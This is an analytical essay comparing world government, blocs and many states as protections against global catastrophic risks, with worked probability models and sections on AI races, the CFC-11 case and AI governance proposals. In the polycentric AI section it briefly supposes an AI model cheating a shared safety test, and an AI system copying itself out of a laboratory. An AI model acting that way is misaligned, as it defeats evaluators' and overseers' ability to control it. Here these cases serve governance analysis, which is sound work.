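| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |

To keep the total risk at 1% with 200 jurisdictions, each one would need a q of about 1 in 20,000. No government has a long enough record to show it is that reliable.

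### Mistaken bans and mistaken permissions

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising managers who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two managers approve it in turn. In a polyarchy, either manager can approve it alone, so more good projects and more bad ones are accepted.

Separate countries form a polyarchy when any one of them can use a technology without the others' consent. A global regime that requires several approvals is closer to a hierarchy. Suppose five regulators each independently permit a safe activity with probability 0.8 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2.

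| Permissions needed | Safe activity goes ahead | Dangerous activity goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 67% |
| Two of five | 99% | 26% |
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |

A single world regulator with the same judgement would allow the safe activity 80% of the time and the dangerous one 20% of the time. Five separate regulators would almost never all block the safe activity, but at least one of them would allow the dangerous activity more than three times as often as the single regulator. Diversity therefore makes mistaken bans less likely but mistaken permissions more likely.

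The better arrangement depends on how much harm a mistaken permission would do. Sah (1991) explains in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that a committee should require the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth having on average. If safe and dangerous activities are equally common in the example above, requiring three approvals, a simple majority, is best when the harm from a dangerous activity is about as large as the benefit from a safe one. Requiring four becomes better once the harm exceeds four times the benefit, and requiring all five once it exceeds 64 times. Above 1,024 times, even five approvals are not enough evidence, and the activity should stay banned. Requiring just one makes sense only if the harm is less than a sixty-fourth of the benefit.

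This result is a strong argument against leaving world-threatening technology to whichever government is most willing to allow it, but it assumes that everyone shares both the benefit and the harm. If a drug's effects stay in the country that licenses it, each regulator can decide for its own patients.

Sah mostly favors dispersed authority. He compares political leaders to investment managers. A family that divides its savings among many managers can expect the same average return as with one, but with less risk of a terrible result. In his view, outcomes vary much more under dictatorships than where power is dispersed, because a country with one powerful ruler may get Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or Idi Amin of Uganda. But this argument works only if each manager controls just one share of the money. If any manager could lose all of it, hiring more of them would increase the danger.

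He also thinks requiring several approvals especially harms unfamiliar ideas. Almost every large office equipment company failed to see a market for photocopying, and Xerox was the exception. A committee of those companies would probably have rejected the idea.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a government that is neither selfish nor reckless can permit something dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of an initiative, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and that member's estimate tends to be too high.

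In their example, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the initiative is −1. A single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

Bostrom and his co-authors imagine twenty countries that can each cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

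People can often avoid the unilateralist's curse by obeying the law, but national laws do not help when the effects are global, because the country that rates an initiative most highly is the most likely to allow it. Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote among those able to act does nearly as well as perfect knowledge would. It is harder to say who should vote. Arguably, the vote should exclude any country that intends to go ahead whatever the result and include people who cannot act but would suffer the consequences.

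Governments can also reduce the danger without a vote, by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In another of the paper's examples, each member of a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it is above 1. Sah similarly concludes that in a polyarchy, a manager whose approval is final should be stricter, partly because others have already turned down some of the projects on offer. This remedy works only for governments that care about everyone, because one that expects to keep the profits while foreigners share the damage has no reason to be stricter.

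Giving every country a veto creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic country then decides. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a veto, and so does every signatory to a treaty that takes effect only when all have ratified it. In the table above, requiring all five permissions blocks two-thirds of safe activities.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that people who defied the majority have done a great deal of good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape. The essay argues that society already punishes dissent in many ways, so a rule in favour of conformity would only slow progress further. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, but suspect that people remember the successes of lone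 dissenters better than their failures.

The objection is convincing for most of life. But if Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would only have wasted some time washing their hands, so his example is weak evidence about an irreversible decision that could kill people everywhere.

### When anyone could cause the disaster

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been useful or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, the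 world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would choose destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from common materials. The danger would then depend on the number of people rather than the number of governments. If one person in 100 million wanted to use such a bomb, a world of eight billion would contain 80 such people. Merging all countries into one would not change that number, so it would help only if the world government caught people whom some national governments would have missed.

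Bostrom connects the vulnerable world hypothesis to surveillance as well as global governance because he thinks that, if any individual could make a devastating weapon, even one state that failed to monitor its citizens would be unacceptable. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he thinks the protection that surveillance and global governance could provide must be weighed against the risk of tyranny. The fact that no past invention has destroyed civilization is only weak evidence that future ones will be safe.

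### Races and wars

The formula treats q as fixed, but rivals can raise it for one another. Suppose two countries are equally close to building the same powerful AI system. With careful testing, the system has a 5% chance of causing a global disaster. A country that skips the tests will finish first but raise the chance of disaster to 20%. Each country values its own victory at 100, its rival's at 20 and a disaster at 0.

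If both countries test carefully, each has an even chance of winning, and the average payoff is 0.95 × 60 = 57. If only one hurries, it gets 0.8 × 100 = 80 and the other gets 0.8 × 20 = 16. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 0.8 × 60 = 48. Both are worse off than if they had tested, and the danger to everyone else has quadrupled.

Hostility matters here as much as the number of countries. If each valued the other's victory at 80, a country whose rival tested would get about 86 from testing too, and only 80 from hurrying. In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a race between any number of teams and found that additional teams and greater hostility can both increase the danger. Surprisingly, so can better information about rivals' progress.

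War is the oldest danger of having separate states. Two hundred countries make 19,900 pairs that could fight, though most never will. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi follows the political scientist James Fearon in explaining war as a failed bargain. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning some disputed land, they could divide it 60–40 and avoid fighting. But each has reasons to hide its real strength, so they may not agree on the odds. Even if they did agree, the stronger country could use its new land to demand the rest, and no authority can hold it to the deal.

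A world state could enforce such bargains, although it could still have civil wars. It would also remove deterrence, which Somin, in his Cato Institute essay, credits with much of the world's success in avoiding nuclear war since 1945. That success may not last. If deterrence had only a 0.5% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 39%.

### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

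Defection is usually hard to measure because governments seldom announce that they are breaking an agreement. An exception involves CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out such gases, and they reported that production for uses like foam had ended worldwide by 2010.

In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2013, although they should have been falling. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had recorded growing pulses of the gas. Some of the researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that they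 used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution would have travelled to the stations. The simulations pointed mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2008 and 2012, largely from old foam and equipment. From 2014 to 2017, its emissions were roughly 7,000 tonnes a year higher. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* attributes around 60% of the worldwide increase to the region and says the gas probably came from new production that violated the Protocol.

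The atmospheric measurements could not identify the factories. But according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites. By 2019 eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, lower than before the rise. Exposure probably helped to end the production, but it may not have been the only cause, because production seems to have fallen in 2017 and 2018.

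The ozone layer's recovery does not seem to have been substantially delayed. However, new foam in eastern China may contain up to 112,000 tonnes of additional CFC-11, which will leak out slowly. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports that the region also still released about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another restricted gas. Manufacturers use it to make CFC-11, but they can also legally use it as a raw material for other products.

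This is a fairly encouraging case for a world of separate states. Instruments in neighbouring countries detected the violation, and it ended without a world police force. The immediate culprits also seem to have been companies breaking Chinese law, and a world government would have had to police the same companies.

But CFC-11 was an easy case in two ways. Foreigners can measure the gas in the air without permission, whereas a secret laboratory or a computer program may leave no such evidence. Damage to the ozone layer also depends on total emissions over many years, so a delay of about five years in finding the source was tolerable, but an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks.

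### Could a few large powers be enough?

Somin argues that global problems don't need a global authority if a few large powers can solve them together. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, so an agreement among them could greatly reduce emissions even if nobody else joined. He also thinks free-riding is less tempting in a small group, because each member is so large that the agreement would probably collapse without it, leaving nothing to free-ride on.

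This reply works for problems that depend on a total. If countries responsible for 80% of emissions cut them by half, the world's emissions fall by 40%. It helps less against an accident that a single country could cause, unless only the large powers can cause it. Five capable governments, each with a q of 1%, have a 5% chance of at least one disaster between them, compared with 87% for two hundred.

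Dangerous capabilities sometimes stay confined to a few states. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, eight decades after the first ones were built, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. Capabilities based on biology and software may spread faster. An open-weight AI model gives the same abilities to every government and group that downloads it. If dangerous capabilities spread this way, the large powers would have to control what happens in other countries, and their agreement would start to resemble a global regime.

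Somin adds that large powers may fail to act because they honestly disagree, and that this inaction can be good if the proposed action is a mistake. He also admits that world government might be the only answer to some grave danger, though he wants people to be much more sceptical of such claims.

### Can defence keep up with attack?

More potential attackers matter less if everyone has a good defence. In a draft about conflict between superintelligent AI systems, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple way to think about this. An attack succeeds if:

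attack time < lag + defence time

Attack time is how long the attacker needs to prepare, defence time is how long the defender needs, and the lag is how much later the defender starts. An attack that takes 30 days to prepare will fail if the defender starts 15 days late and needs 3 days, but one that takes 6 days will succeed if the defender starts 60 days late, however good the defence is.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also explain why computer security favours attackers when both sides invest little, but may favour defenders when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker finds one at random and the defender finds and fixes one at random, there is only a 1% chance that they found the same flaw. A defender who fixes 90 has a 90% chance of stopping an attacker who has found one flaw, but only about a one-in-three chance of stopping an attacker who has found ten, so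 the defender has to fix nearly all of them to be safe.

The Covid pandemic shows how a virus can spread before a vaccine is ready, although it was not an attack. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the virus had reached most of the world by the end of March. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Better ventilation and stocks of good masks would have shortened the time needed to mount a defence, because they work even against new airborne viruses. A vaccine protects against a narrower range of viruses, so several attackers with different viruses could overwhelm vaccine makers who could have handled a single virus.

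Even after a defence has been invented, it may also have to reach almost everybody to work, whereas a destructive technology may need just one user. Defence can probably remove some dangers, such as many computer viruses, but it would be unwise to count on it for all of them.

### When some jurisdictions are riskier than others

Most governments have no laboratory that could cause a world-spanning disaster, so it is misleading to give all 200 the same q. If qᵢ is the risk from jurisdiction i, the total risk is:

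1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

Suppose 190 jurisdictions pose no risk, nine have a risk of 0.5% each, and one has a risk of 10%. The chance of disaster is 14%, far below 87%. The improvement comes from the lower average risk, because the chance would be almost the same if all 200 jurisdictions had that average risk. But the risk is much easier to reduce when it is concentrated. Bringing the worst jurisdiction down to 0.5% would cut the chance of disaster to about 5%, while halving the risk in each of the other nine would cut it only to 12%.

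That is a reason to direct help and pressure at a few places rather than create a new authority over everyone, provided people know which places are dangerous. They may find out only after an accident, and the riskiest government may be powerful enough to ignore pressure.

The formula also assumes that governments decide independently. If they all copied one rulebook with a 1% chance of permitting the disaster, the total risk would be 1%, however many governments there were. Hanson's example of human cloning fits this. Conformity therefore makes defection rarer, but it also makes governments poor backups for one another. Greater independence would better protect the world from mistaken bans but expose it to more mistaken permissions, and it is hard to get that protection without the added exposure.

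### A future that nobody chose

Competition between jurisdictions could also make the world worse without any accident or war. Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

The spread of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, although nobody had decided that humanity should live this way, or could have decided it at the time.

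Something similar could happen with digital minds, if people learn to make them. Employers could copy the hardest-working ones and alter them to work harder still. A country that forbade this would fall behind those that allowed it. Bostrom has suggested that, in an extreme case, such minds might stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete.

Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination between states could do the same, as the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey did on a small scale in the 1970s, when they took turns at the best spots and enforced the system themselves. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman islanders could before ships reached them. If the future is bound to be evolutionary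 without at least one of these, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

With probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60%, for example, the result is at least 25%. Assadi does not defend any particular figure. A person can dismiss the danger only if they are very confident in at least one of the three remedies, or fairly confident in all of them.

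The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that competition must win unless one of the remedies is adopted. Many countries have restricted nuclear power for decades and have not disappeared, although Assadi thinks the restrictions make them less competitive. Assadi replies that the present may be unusual, because technology changes too quickly for the most competitive practices to take over and most countries are rich enough to tolerate some inefficiency. If growth eventually stops, those practices would have much longer to spread, and rising populations could bring incomes back down to subsistence.

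An evolutionary future would not necessarily be bad. Competition helped produce the modern world, and most people would prefer living in it to living as early farmers did. Hanson has nearly the opposite worry, that without competition harmful habits would spread until humanity declined. Both worries could be justified, since competition removes habits that weaken a society, whether or not people value them.

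Assadi quotes Caplan's warning about global totalitarianism and suggests that coordination between states may be a more promising remedy than a world government. A world government also might not end competition permanently. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time in which the Earth can support life, and competition could begin again when it broke up.

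## Which arrangement guards against which risk

A world government could stop a careless country from releasing a dangerous virus, but nobody outside could correct that government if it went wrong. Leaving every country free has the opposite effect. Most proposals fall somewhere between, and they differ mainly in how many subjects a common authority decides and whether it has its own means of force. Six arrangements cover most of the range:

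- **World state:** one government decides every subject for everyone and has the only army.
- **Federal world state:** a central government controls war and dangerous technology. Its regions make most other laws and may keep some armed forces.
- **Narrow global agency:** one body makes and enforces rules on a single subject, such as large AI projects. Countries keep their armies and decide everything else.
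- **A few large blocs:** perhaps three to five governments divide the world between them, with no authority above them.
- **Many states with a common floor:** a short list of limits binds every state, and each decides everything else. Unlike an agency, nobody can lengthen the list without the states' agreement, and they share the work of enforcing it.
- **Many states without a floor:** governments may cooperate, but no limit binds them all.

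The table rates how well each arrangement protects people from seven risks. The ratings are judgements. The last row covers the Manchester Compact, a British proposal of November 2026 for international limits on AI.

| Risk | World state | Federal world state | Narrow global agency | A few large blocs | Many states, common floor | Many states, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster caused by one defector | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
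| War | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Mistaken permanent ban | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| Global tyranny | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Stagnation under poor goals | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Local tyranny | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Local accidents | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| *Manchester Compact* | | | | | *If binding* | *If voluntary* |

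Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because a local accident matters far less than a disaster that kills everyone. Several entries are also open to dispute.

An agency rates only "fair" against a single defector because finding a violation is easier than ending it. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. A world state rates "good" because it could have sent troops, but that rating assumes that dangerous technology needs a laboratory or a large computing centre, since even a world state would struggle to watch every home.

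**War.** Three blocs rate "poor" because any war between them would involve most of the world, even though only three pairs could fight. A federation rates "fair" because regions with their own forces can fight the centre, as in the American Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 people.

Blocs guard surprisingly well against a mistaken permanent ban, because the first two or three independent decision-makers provide most of the protection. A bloc with its own scientists and industry may be more independent than 50 small countries that copy one rulebook. Because states may copy each other in this way, the "good" rating for many states without a floor is generous.

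No arrangement gets a "good" rating against **global tyranny**. Under a world state, a single failure would be enough to cause it. Separate states protect people well only while nobody has a large lead in AI. A joint AGI project run by several democracies would begin as a bloc and might end as a world state.

**Stagnation.** Many states are unlikely to all pursue the same poor goal. But competition between them could still push the world towards a future that almost nobody wants, so a rating of "good" here does not mean that the future will be good.

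**Local tyranny.** A decent federal government can protect people from a bad regional one, and people can also move away. Black Americans in the segregated South eventually had both remedies. About six million left between 1910 and 1970, and in 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black students could attend school. But federal governments had tolerated segregation for decades before that. The rating would fall to "poor" if the federal government became tyrannical.

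### Adding two risks together

A simple model can combine the danger of everyone making the same mistake with the danger of one defector. Suppose each jurisdiction has a 10% chance (p) of making a lasting mistake, such as banning a vital technology. The world suffers permanently only if all of them make it, and a tenth of these mistakes (β) have a cause that affects everyone. Each jurisdiction also has a 1% chance (q) of permitting a worldwide disaster. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk with n jurisdictions is:

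1 − (1 − βp − ((1 − β)p)ⁿ)(1 − q)ⁿ

The purpose of a common floor would be to reduce q. The last column is based on the assumption that it cuts q to 0.1% without adding any danger of its own.

| Jurisdictions | Total risk without a floor | Total risk with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 19% | 3.0% |

Without a floor, two jurisdictions work best, and eleven or more work worse than one. Adding a floor makes any number from two to twenty work fairly well. A floor is therefore most useful where there are already many jurisdictions and people do not want to merge them.

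These totals count both outcomes as equally bad. If a disaster caused by a defector were ten times as bad as a lasting mistake, a single government would do slightly better than two without a floor. If a lasting mistake were ten times as bad, three jurisdictions would be best. The ideal number stays small in both cases because a second and third jurisdiction remove most of the risk of a lasting mistake, while every new one adds to the risk of a defector causing a disaster.

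### When the enforcer is the danger

A floor also needs somebody to enforce it, and capture of that enforcer is a danger of its own. Let c be the chance that this happens and ruins things for the whole world. With twenty jurisdictions and a floor, the total risk becomes:

1 − 0.97(1 − c)

How large c can be before the floor stops being worthwhile depends on the alternative.

| Alternative | Its total risk | The floor is better if c is below |
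|---|---|---|
| Twenty jurisdictions without a floor | 19% | 17% |
| One world government | 11% | 8% |
| Two jurisdictions without a floor | 3.8% | 0.8% |

If the enforcer is as likely to go wrong as any government in the model, so that c is 10%, the total risk is about 13%. That is lower than the risk with twenty jurisdictions and no floor, but higher than the risk with a single world government, which has the same chance of going wrong and fewer defectors.

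The floor is much safer if the enforcer has little power to abuse when captured. A body that can only inspect laboratories and publish its findings might cover up an ally's violations, but it could not conquer anyone. If there is a 10% chance of capture, and a captured enforcer has only a one-in-four chance of extending its power over everything else, c falls to 2.5% and the total risk to about 5%. Limiting the enforcer's powers can therefore reduce the risk as much as choosing honest people to run it.

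### What the model leaves out

War is the most important omission. If war between two blocs had more than about a 7% chance of ruining the world, the blocs would be more dangerous than a single world government that had no civil wars. With a 39% chance that nuclear deterrence fails within a century, as in the earlier example, war would exceed that threshold even if only one failure in five destroyed civilisation.

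The model is also biased against small countries, because it assigns each of them the same q as a world government. If a world government had to supervise all the laboratories of the twenty countries it replaced, and did so no better than they had, its risk of permitting a disaster would still be about 18%, and its total risk would be 26%. Unification reduces the risk of permitting a disaster only if it improves supervision or ends a race between countries.

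The formula also doesn't account for recovery. A world government might correct a mistaken ban after twenty years, but extinction is permanent. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for choosing an exact number of governments.

### Can a floor stay narrow?

Somin doubts that a constitution could confine a world government to a few subjects. He argues in his Cato Institute essay that central power in the United States, Canada and Australia has tended to grow, and that constitutional limits often give way in a crisis. Politicians defend regional powers only when it suits their party, which he calls "fair weather federalism".

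Australia fits Somin's account well. The federal government took over income tax from the states during the Second World War, and the states never got it back. Canada fits less well, because its provinces are arguably more powerful now than its founders intended in 1867. Somin accepts that federalism has kept some governments less centralised than they would otherwise have been.

He also worries that a powerful global body could become a world state without being called one. He thinks this might be more dangerous than an open attempt to create a world government, because voters would be slower to notice.

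The United Nations has already expanded its role in this way during a crisis. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Security Council ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Earlier orders had usually dealt with a particular country or conflict, but this one set a general rule with no end date, and no national parliament had voted on it beforehand.

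Some international bodies keep a narrow role. The Universal Postal Union has coordinated mail between countries since 1874 without gaining power over anything else. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave because it thought the Union's rates made Chinese parcels too cheap to send to America. Members changed the rules the next year, and the United States stayed. The Union had to respond because it has no police and a large member could credibly threaten to leave.

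Free exit does not suit a floor against worldwide disasters, because the country most likely to cause a disaster could leave too. The floor has to be hard to leave and hard to expand, but the usual protections for one requirement can weaken the other.

A limit belongs in the global floor, the list of rules that bind every country, only if breaking it in one country could do irreversible harm everywhere. A ban on releasing engineered viruses would qualify, but rules on drug licensing or fake images would not. Adding a limit could require the consent of nearly all members. Torbjörn Tännsjö's objection to schemes that mix global and national authority still applies, since somebody must settle disputes about what the list means. A court could do so, but states that had kept their armies could defy it. That would protect them if the court were captured, but it would also let states that broke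 the rules ignore a fair ruling.

### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. Supporters must therefore win a vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win one to remove it.

Governments often renew expiring rules with little difficulty. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Congress set several new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It renewed them repeatedly, and some lapsed only in 2020. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995.

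Sunset clauses can also end a limit that people still need. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

For the most important limits, it may be better to put an expiry date on the enforcer's powers than on the limits themselves. If members did not renew those powers, the limit would remain law and they could appoint somebody else to enforce it. Bans whose value is less certain could expire too. Suppose members review a mistaken ban every ten years and have a 30% chance of lifting it each time. The ban has a 17% chance of surviving five reviews, whereas one that nobody can reopen is certain to remain.

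Those reviews would need evidence, which nobody could gather under a complete ban. The floor could allow supervised research at one or two sites. That would bring back a little of the danger, but reviewers would no longer have to rely only on the guesses that led to the ban.

### Several watchmen

Another way to restrain an enforcer is to have more than one. Some people imagine several "watchmen" whose only job would be to prevent violence and the most dangerous uses of technology. They could all watch the whole world, or each could watch its own territory, which would let people move away from a watchman they disliked.

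Suppose there are four watchmen, each with an independent 5% chance of capture. A captured watchman ignores real violations and tries to use force against innocent people.

| Arrangement | Chance that violations go unstopped somewhere | Chance that captured watchmen can misuse force |
|---|---|---|
| One watchman for the world | 5% | 5%, worldwide |
| Four, each with its own territory | 19% | 19%, in at least one territory |
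| Four worldwide, each able to act alone | 0.0006% | 19%, worldwide |
| Four worldwide, any two must agree to act | 0.05% | 1.4%, worldwide |
| Four worldwide, all must agree to act | 19% | 0.0006%, worldwide |

Separate territories protect people well against global tyranny, because all four watchmen would have to become tyrannical at once, but poorly against a virus, because one negligent watchman exposes everybody. This arrangement therefore suits harms that stay within a territory, and ordinary independent states may guard against those just as well.

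Requiring any two of four watchmen to agree works best against worldwide dangers. This resembles the two-person rule for handling nuclear weapons, but with four watchmen, one who is captured or stubborn cannot block the rest. If c were 1.4%, the total risk for twenty jurisdictions with a floor would be about 4%.

These figures assume that the watchmen are independent. If a tenth of captures had a shared cause, such as a hidden flaw in AI software that all four used, the chance of an unstopped violation under the two-watchman rule would rise about tenfold, to 0.5%. The honest watchmen would also have to be strong enough to restrain a captured one, which would be very hard if it had nuclear weapons.

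### Lessons from trade, the environment and security

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international agreements to compare the advantages of one central institution with those of many overlapping ones.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best example of central power. It applies common trade rules so effectively that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with it. Cihon and his co-authors treat this mainly as evidence of how much a central body can achieve. It is also a warning for anyone who wants a central body with a narrow remit, because the WTO influenced environmental policy without formal authority over it.

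Trade talks also became much slower as they grew. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. A delay like that would be a serious problem for AI governance, because AI changes a great deal in seven and a half years.

Environmental agreements show the drawbacks of having many separate bodies. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace gases that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. This made it harder to cut emissions under climate treaties, and governments did not agree to phase down the replacements until 2016. Hundreds of environmental agreements also require hundreds of meetings and reports, which poorer countries struggle to keep up with.

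However, a single agreement with many members tends to be weak. Negotiators made most of the 2015 Paris climate agreement's obligations non-binding so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Every country thus accepted a weaker agreement to include the United States, which later left anyway.

Campaigners frustrated with slow talks on landmines moved to a new forum and won a ban in 1997. Their freedom to go elsewhere led to a stronger treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Powerful countries can use the same tactic to avoid rules by taking an issue to whichever body suits them. Cihon and colleagues find that this "forum shopping" can help or harm, and that most successful examples have been American.

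Capture is a danger under both designs. A central institution gives lobbyists one place to apply pressure, and the paper cites undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But if there are many institutions, only rich countries and companies can afford to send people to all of them.

The paper also argues that a network provides redundancy, because it fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, whereas a single central body has no backup. This is true, but the same few governments fund and staff many international bodies, so a dispute between the United States and China could paralyse most of them together.

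The paper cautiously concludes that a well-designed central body for AI could be better than many separate ones, but that a badly designed one that nobody could replace might be worse. It recommends watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate, and deal with problems that nobody yet covers. It also warns that a new institution may not help if the real obstacle is rivalry between powerful states.

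### Polycentric proposals for AI

Polycentric governance means government by several overlapping centres of authority that adjust to one another, with none in overall command. The political economist Elinor Ostrom recommended it for climate change, partly because cities, countries and groups of countries can start work without waiting for a global agreement. Several people have since proposed versions of it for AI.

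The simplest arrangement is to make national rules fit together. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends "regulatory interoperability", meaning deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules. Companies could comply more cheaply and would find it harder to seek out the country with the laxest rules. But countries would also share their mistakes. If twenty governments accept the same test of whether a model is safe, a model that cheats on it can be released in all twenty countries. Governments could avoid much of this risk by using the same format for incident reports while running different tests.

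In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) concentrates on what happens after prevention fails. Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and others each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Suppose an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory. A cloud company might plan to suspend suspicious accounts once the laboratory warned it, while the laboratory might plan to investigate privately for a week. Comparing the plans beforehand would reveal the conflict.

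A public authority would keep the register, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, to make capture harder. Companies might have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. This arrangement is close to a minimal common authority, because it coordinates decisions without making them. It would do little about a government that filed a false plan, and the register would be valuable to spies.

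*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and businesses. It argues that these systems now influence society in ways that other institutions need to balance, without claiming that the systems are persons. It proposes adapting federalism and the separation of powers to keep any of the four from dominating. But it assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy and leaves other political systems for separate study. The design might therefore help prevent an AI-enabled coup in a democracy, but it does not address how the United States and China could restrain each other.

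The world could also divide into blocs without anyone choosing it. Chan and Alden, of the foreign policy think tank LSE IDEAS, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 group of rich democracies and by China could split technical standards and disrupt AI supply chains. They also warn that new global mechanisms could lack substance. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The agreement is a step towards blocs, but the nine governments are still far from forming a single jurisdiction.

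### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent current attempt at a common floor for AI comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which he wants to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
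- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on human control and independent checks could become the kind of narrow limits a floor needs. The last guardrail is much broader, and a government could use it to justify controlling almost any use of AI. Human control alone also does not guard against tyranny, since an AI system that perfectly obeyed a dictator would satisfy it. Burnham says elected governments should shape AI's future, but the G20 includes unelected governments.

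If the Compact became binding, with inspectors and consequences, it would belong in the table under "many states, common floor". A voluntary Compact would leave the world in the last column. Stan (2026) points out in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the G20 cannot compel anyone, although governments often cite its language when they make their own rules.

Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Burnham is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries. Many of them could not otherwise test advanced models, but if they all relied on the institute's tests, they would all miss whatever the institute misses.

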